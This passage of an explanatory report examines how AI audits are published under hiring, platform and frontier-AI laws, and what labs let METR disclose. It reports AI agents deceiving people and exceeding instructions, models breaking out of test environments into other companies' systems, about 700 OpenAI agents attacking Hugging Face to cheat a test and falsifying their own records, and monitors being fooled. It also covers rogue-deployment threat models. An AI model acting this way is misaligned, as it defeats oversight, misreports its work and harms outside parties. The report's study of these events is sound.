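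Other problems are invisible even to a careful reader. Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them, and for these the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 500 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men score above the median, the published ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if 80 of the top 100 scores belong to men. If the employer interviews only those 100 people, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

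The rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, provided the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each assess 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Nine of them select half of each group, while the tenth selects 30% of the women and 50% of the men. The pooled rates are 48% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.96. The tenth employer can post that figure even though its own ratio is 0.60.

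The ratio cannot show why one group does worse, or whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that selected people at random would score close to 1.0 in a large sample. The required figures also omit age and disability. Wright and colleagues prefer to call these audits "disparate impact studies", because the audits measure one type of bias against a narrow set of groups.

### How many employers published anything

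For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for the required disclosures from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants, which employers must also provide, from 13.

This does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without an audit report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's definition leaves employers much room to decide this. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions that people reached on other grounds. A company that describes the score as one consideration among several can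 conclude that it need not disclose anything. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law, a condition that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because an employer sees its result before posting anything, and one with a bad result has a strong reason to reconsider whether the law applies to it. Most hiring tools may still have ratios that high.

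Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched more widely and found more reports but a similar pattern. They collected every bias audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although nearly all of these companies use some kind of hiring software.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In the resulting audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found hardly any violations (one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement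 Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's guide). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies.

The same guide reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. Few complaints are to be expected when employers disclose nothing, because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about. *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter from the Office of the New York State Comptroller, similarly reports that the city had particular trouble identifying violations where employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, and that applicants were often unaware of the tools. Relying on complaints therefore makes a disclosure law least effective against the companies that disclose the least.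 The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU gives auditors of large platforms a much broader task. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, every platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, such as explaining why it removed a post, assessing the risks its recommendation system creates, and keeping a public archive of advertisements. The audit also covers any codes of conduct the platform has signed.

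The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why, so it should at least show some evidence of any obstruction by the platform.

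The platform sends the complete report to the European Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is based. It must also publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, as well as anything that could create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users, but it must give the regulators its reasons. Platforms published the first reports in November 2024.

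Auditors grade a platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A video platform that met 59 of 60 duties and failed only the duty to handle users' complaints promptly would get the same overall opinion as a platform that failed 40. Readers therefore have to go through the separate conclusions, because they would learn very little from a count of platforms with negative opinions.

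In this example, the public version would give the sample and the failure. It might omit the confidence level at which the platform's software removes a video automatically, because people who post banned material could use the figure to stay just below it. The Commission would see the figure and could judge whether it was sensible.

A platform whose audit opinion is not positive also receives recommendations. It has one month to adopt a report explaining how it has carried them out or justifying what it did instead. It publishes this report too, so the public learns both what the auditor found and how the company responded. The weak point is that some of the criteria are hard to judge. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform has an archive of advertisements, but will find it much harder to decide whether the platform has diligently assessed the risks to public debate.

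### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires less outside auditing than the Digital Services Act, and less of the result will be made public. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, score borrowers or act as safety components in machinery. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

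Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, assess their own systems, which is at best a first-party audit. Providers of certain biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless they have fully applied recognised technical standards. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often also require a notified body.

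A notified body that examines a biometric system can see the technical documentation and the training and test data. If it has exhausted every other reasonable way to verify compliance, it can also ask for access to the model, including its parameters. Few outside auditors get this white-box access elsewhere. But the body issues only a certificate, and the evidence remains confidential.

The provider keeps the technical file for ten years and hands it over when an authority asks. For most stand-alone systems, the public can see an entry in an EU database that includes the system's purpose, a short description of how it works, the provider's declaration that it complies, and the instructions for use. The instructions have to state the system's expected accuracy, so people outside the company would learn something about its performance, but not how the assessor reached a verdict or what nearly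 failed.

None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. So there is no evidence yet about how well providers assess themselves under the Act.

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Act doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor, although the AI Office can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice commit to using outside evaluators in many cases and to sending their full safety reports to the AI Office. They have to publish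 a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks.

### California's reports without audits

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on frontier developers to report on themselves. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A company that used no outside evaluators can report that it used none.

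*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to verify the companies' claims. The paper describes this as a way to gather evidence for later policy. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

So far the trust is better developed than the verification. The state's main source of independent information ought to be reports of things going wrong, but SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers four situations:

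- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

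"Catastrophic" means that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 would probably fall outside this definition. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion counts only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. Theft of a frontier model's weights that injures nobody would not count under the first category either, and it is hard to see why a state that wanted early warnings would exclude it. Singer and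 colleagues want California to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

A company has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public is to get an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027.

### The Illinois audit

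Illinois has added the outside check that California lacks. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

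The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the outcome. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to work on the company's premises and take no notes or copies.

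The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, much of which requires the company to follow a framework it wrote itself. A company whose framework allows a lot of risk could pass easily, much as Google passed a privacy assessment against its own goals. Besides giving a verdict, the report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and set out the audit's method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. A reader who gets all this information can judge how demanding the audit was.

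Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

Oddly, the state gets no more than the public does. The company sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and if they ask for the auditor's report, the company may make the same kinds of redactions before showing it to them. The Act exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit, but they gave the state no routine way to get one. The company must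 keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

The penalties are light for companies of this size. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit could cost more than that, so a company willing to accept the publicity might save money in the first year by skipping the audit. Later violations cost up to $3 million each.

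Other states are preparing for audits but don't yet require them. The campaign group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors, and that California passed two measures in 2026, one to develop standards for auditors and one to create a public register of them. These steps will probably affect who does audits more than what the public learns from them.

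### The White House accord and the federal bills

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

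Mascellino describes four layers of control. A company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. The auditor's findings go to the directors, but none of the four layers involves reporting them to a government agency or the public. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

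The companies agreed on dates in December. They will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditor's job has also become vaguer. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, instead describes an internal team and an external auditor who "monitor model safety". These are different tasks, and a company could hire an auditor to do either.

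Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells these assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is correct. Without agreed standards, a reader can judge an assessment only by seeing its scope and method, which makes publication more important.

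Congress is considering several proposals but has passed none. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations". Three other proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *Transformer*'s *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Any bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

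The Illinois Act lets a company comply by following a federal law instead, if the state has designated that law as at least roughly equivalent and the law also requires independent audits.

### Confidential reports or public ones?

Some people want auditors to report confidentially to a regulator, not to the public. The better argument for this is security, because some findings would help attackers and even a redacted report can reveal useful information. An attacker who sees a blacked-out paragraph under the heading "biological weapons", next to the words "material deviation", learns where to look for weaknesses.

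The other argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. An engineer may speak more freely to an auditor if the conversation won't appear in a newspaper, and a company may hand over fewer doubtful documents if it expects plaintiffs' lawyers to read the result. Auditors may also soften a published criticism to keep a client. These effects are plausible, but there is little evidence from AI of how large they are. Facebook's civil rights auditors severely criticised the company in a report they knew the public would read. The argument is also much stronger for interview notes and working papers, which probably do need protection. Illinois exempts them from freedom-of-information requests if they reach the state. Publishing an audit's scope, method and conclusion seems less likely to stop an auditor from speaking frankly.

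The argument for publishing audits is that somebody has to check the regulator. The best evidence comes from New York City, where the Comptroller found potential violations that the department in charge had missed. The Comptroller has official powers and might have found them even if the files had been confidential. But Wright et al. and Gerchick et al., who had no such powers, could count the missing audits only because the law required employers to post audits publicly.

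A regulator may also come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked for informal reports from staff at the federal centre that sets standards for advanced AI, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If confidential audit reports went only to that centre, outsiders could not tell whether it had ignored a finding because the finding was weak or because it was inconvenient. In September a group of advocates had already asked the president to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, whose criteria and results were not public at that point. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), also argued that the government should develop the framework openly.

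The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company can produce both a full audit report and a public version that omits confidential details. The Digital Services Act requires this when a platform wants to withhold something. A weakness can then stay secret while the rest of the audit is published. Auditors may still be less candid because they know their main conclusions will become public, but that seems an acceptable drawback when a company's products affect millions of people.

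A company may be tempted to classify an embarrassing paragraph as a trade secret, so it matters who can compare the redacted and full versions. In the EU, the Commission holds both versions and the company's reasons for the redactions, so it can challenge a redaction that protects only the company's reputation. In Illinois, the Attorney General will normally see only the redacted version and the company's description of what it removed. The auditor will know whether that description is accurate, but may be bound by a confidentiality agreement that the Act allows the company to impose.

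## What companies have let auditors publish

No law in force yet requires frontier developers to let outside auditors publish anything. Several developers have voluntarily granted auditors access, usually on terms that give the company some control over what the auditors publish. Companies that use AI in more ordinary business have allowed much less.

### Ordinary corporate audits

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people involved in AI ethics auditing across seven countries. The audits followed the same stages as financial audits, but were weak in reporting externally, involving stakeholders and measuring whether an audit had succeeded. Auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, which reflects regulators' emphasis on technical risks.

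AI audits therefore stop resembling financial audits at publication, the stage that matters most to outsiders. A listed company's shareholders receive the auditor's opinion with the annual accounts, while an AI auditor's report tends to stay with the client. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, but the finding is credible because auditors have no obvious reason to understate how much of their work gets published.

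AstraZeneca, a drug company, was unusually open. Mökander and Floridi observed it for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit, and published their account in 2022 as *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. The main difficulties were familiar management problems: applying the same standards across a decentralised company, deciding what the audit should cover, getting staff to change how they worked, and measuring the results. The account could be very useful to another company planning an audit, but it would be of little use to a patient who wanted to know how well one of AstraZeneca's models works, because the researchers studied the audit process and did not report the auditor's findings.

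Frontier developers have let auditors publish more, though mostly one auditor, METR, the non-profit that now has a team inside Anthropic. METR takes no payment for assessing companies, though it accepts free access and usage credits. This makes it a third-party auditor, but it still depends on the companies' consent. It lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. It produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

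### Four companies in one report

The broadest of these exercises is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The procedure was as follows:

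1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works).
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
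5. METR wrote the public report.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In some earlier arrangements, METR needed the company's approval for the report itself.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have made it robust enough to survive a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion by testing public products, because it depends on what the internal models can do and how closely staff supervise them.

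Some of the evidence was also new to the public. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), companies privately told METR about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved, and METR added these to a public chart with cases from system cards and its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

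Readers also learned that none of the companies' most capable models could reason through a long series of steps without writing them down. This is reassuring because a company that monitors the written reasoning then has a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. This limit is part of the models' internal design, and outsiders could not have established it from the models' answers alone.

The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Such training could produce reasoning that looks harmless but doesn't reflect what the model is doing. METR lists this claim as a statement by the companies, so it deserves less confidence than something METR tested. A company may well be more careful about what it tells an evaluator with access to its models than about what it posts on its website, but the public still has to take the company's word.

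The most unflattering published evidence came from a test inside Anthropic. A METR researcher spent three weeks acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A current model would therefore find it much harder to do the same. Anthropic let METR publish both findings, though it could reasonably have worried that the first would attract more attention.

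### What the four companies kept back

METR let each company leave the exercise without public notice at any time before the company approved the use of its information. METR names the four companies that stayed, but would not have named any that left. Because a company that disliked its private report could leave, METR had a reason to be accommodating. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the exercise and some of its decisions, including how readily it objected to redactions.

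The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note. The statement about redactions at the top of the report is therefore easy to misread. It says only that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions.

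METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, which is ordinary editorial caution. Readers lose more from its decision to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. They learn that monitoring systems varied in quality, but a regulator deciding which company to visit first would get little help.

One reader commented under METR's online summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. That seems right, because METR needs developers to give it access to unreleased models, which donors cannot do. It does not need developers' fees, since it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

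### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR often sees more than the public does. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one of these reports, which Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions. It also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

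A later review shows what an auditor can add by reading a private version of a company's report alongside the public one. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

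Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below two was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.3 or nearly two. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of research to decide whether a model has reached a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

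The terms of these reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change any conclusions. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Two weeks later, METR published a much more intrusive assessment of Anthropic, from which the company redacted a great deal.

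### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. They did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

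Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They also guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI contributed about 0.8 of the rise from 1 to 2, and other factors, such as hiring, contributed about 0.2.

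Readers can check part of this. The published analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4.

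These figures fit either a doubling or a much smaller change. METR was more confident than the published data alone would justify because it had seen other evidence. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. The 80% figure is especially hard to assess because a benchmark score can show that models improved faster, but not who or what was responsible.

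METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of information is missing. But it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since if faster AI research is the danger, publishing information that speeds it up could increase the risk. But the same reason would justify redacting nearly everything an auditor of research speed would want to cite, and the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Brinsa notes that METR reported the reason without endorsing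 it.

Opinions differ on whether the redactions were an acceptable condition for publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepts them if there was no other way to get the report, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the redactions an important limitation but still considers the central finding significant. Both positions seem reasonable. The public now has an outside estimate of something that only Anthropic could previously measure, but the estimate is closer to an expert's opinion than to a result that others can reproduce.

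Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. When a company redacts a finding, the evaluator still knows what it was. In this case METR did not know the answer either, though it could tell readers that the check had been planned.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. This detail and the dropped check are easy to miss in a long report. AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is close to METR's estimate but omits that the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

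### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. No law required OpenAI to admit them. They took no payment but used free credits worth roughly $400,000 for their experiments.

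The visit was meant to last two days at the end of July. After the team raised questions in its first report to the company about how OpenAI had put together the data, OpenAI invited them back in early August. The team noted in a second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts. On this last visit, the team discovered that a recurring term in the agents' messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name. They would have published this mistake if the investigation had ended after two days.

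The investigators saw more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board the agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They also questioned OpenAI's staff. But they could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues noted, so they could not rerun it under different conditions. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse it.

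The scope covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI set. The questions included what the agents did and in what order, how they collaborated, and why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their assigned task. The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

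The agents also tried to falsify records of their own activity. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Auditors normally worry that a company might alter its files, but here the system under investigation had altered some itself. The investigators could still reconstruct the main events because they had the messages as well as the transcripts. With fewer sources, they might have been unable to tell which records to believe.

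### What OpenAI let the investigators publish

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Where it did, the two sides looked for wording to describe what was missing. If they could not agree on how to describe an important omission, METR was to tell readers in its opening statement that important information was missing. METR reports that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it.

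The best-documented restriction was on quoting the agents' reasoning. The team's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Readers therefore get the substance of the reasoning but often not the exact words, which matter for judging whether an agent understood that it was doing something wrong.

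METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. The investigators stand by their conclusions. The published report reflects badly on OpenAI, since it describes 1,200 agents conspiring to cheat, but outsiders can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without this concern.

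OpenAI published its own report on the incident, but the two accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, which relied on data from OpenAI. The investigators did not see the company's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. If the two reports agreed on the number of agents, for example, that would be weak confirmation, because both counts would come from OpenAI's records.

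The main difference between the two accounts is that OpenAI's covers more. Readers can compare what OpenAI says about the attack with an account by outsiders who read the transcripts. In a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI also described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. The outside team did not examine those events, how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, or its plans to prevent a repetition, so readers cannot use the team's findings to check OpenAI's account of them.

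METR had described a fuller kind of investigation the day before the first visit. According to The Decoder, it would examine what the agents did and under what conditions, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. It was useful, but it did not establish whether the behaviour could happen again.

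### Who learned what

The table compares the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation, with the longer exercise at Anthropic between them.

| | Four companies, February–March 2026 | Anthropic, August–October 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the auditor | The most capable internal models and their raw reasoning; information on how companies used and monitored them | Internal measurements, forecasts and scores; interviews; no access to try unreleased models | Over 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts; no queries to the main model |
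| Told to the company | A private report for each company | The full evidence behind the assessment, before redaction | Private reports, with more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning |
| Told to the public | Joint conclusions about risk, six key facts and a chart of incidents | The main conclusions, a benchmark analysis and a list of missing evidence | A detailed account of the attack, with up to 30 verbatim excerpts |
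| Held back from the public | Some details and company identities; any company that left | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Most verbatim reasoning and some figures |
| Not examined | Anything a company declined to share | The division of computing power between capabilities and safety | Causes in training, related incidents and planned remedies |

The Hugging Face investigation gave the public the most detail, although it was by far the shortest of the three. OpenAI had already admitted the incident and had reason to show that it was cooperating, and an account of what the agents did would do little to help a competitor build a better model. The Frontier Risk Report covered more companies and a more general danger, but readers seldom learn which company a given fact concerns. At Anthropic, METR was studying the information that gives the company its commercial advantage,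 and the public received a conclusion with much of the supporting evidence removed.

A company's formal rights over the text are a poor guide to how much it will withhold. Anthropic had a veto over the October review but removed nothing from it. It had a narrower right over the November assessment, and used it to redact most of the best evidence. Limits on an audit's scope can matter more than vetoes or redactions, because they also keep the auditor from learning the information. OpenAI redacted the wording of some of its agents' reasoning, but it also limited the scope, so nobody from METR or Redwood checked whether its training had caused the attack.

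## Whether published findings lead to action

Anyone can now read that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on another company, or that a METR researcher fooled Anthropic's monitors. A regulator or customer who reads this still has to work out what it means and what they can do about it. If they can do nothing, the audit has informed them but hasn't been of much use.

### Does seeing a system help anyone control it?

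In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known case against relying on transparency. They say most demands for transparency assume that observing a system gives people insight into it, and that this insight gives them the knowledge they need to govern it. The more facts come out, the reasoning goes, the better people can hold the system to account. They list ten limitations of this ideal.

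Some of the ten limits concern how well people can understand what is disclosed. An organisation can hide important records among everything else it releases, for instance by printing out hundreds of reams of paper. Even people with complete access may not be able to explain what a system does. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers could examine every part of the system but could not say exactly where the fault was. Disclosure also describes a system at one moment, so it can become outdated if the system keeps learning from new data.

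Other limitations concern power. Exposure changes behaviour only if the people exposed have something to fear from it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far resisted calls for transparency. If a bad practice continues after everyone knows about it, the public may become more cynical. Transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information. A job applicant who learns that an employer's screening tool works against people like them can hardly ask the employer to use a different one.

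Ananny and Crawford also argue that an algorithmic system includes the people and institutions that use the code, so an observer has to examine them as well as the code. If two employers buy the same résumé-ranking software, one might treat the scores as suggestions while the other rejects everyone below a cut-off. An inspector who read only the code would miss this difference.

The strongest reply is that this is an argument against transparency on its own, and an audit adds some of what is missing. Readers have to understand the auditor's finding but not the system. Diners can use a restaurant's hygiene rating without knowing any microbiology. Not everyone has to read the audit, as long as a capable regulator, journalist or competitor does. *Transparent to whom*, an article on algorithmic accountability, similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a "critical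 audience". Ananny and Crawford offer the limitations of disclosure as a starting point for designing better forms of accountability, not as a reason to reject disclosure.

The reply deals fairly well with the problem of understanding, at least when the report explains what the auditor did, but much less well with the problem of power. An expert audience may understand that a product is harmful and still have no means of making the company fix it. *Audit Cards* makes the related point that audits can do their job only if the evaluations are rigorous and feed into decisions. There is some evidence on whether published findings do influence decisions.

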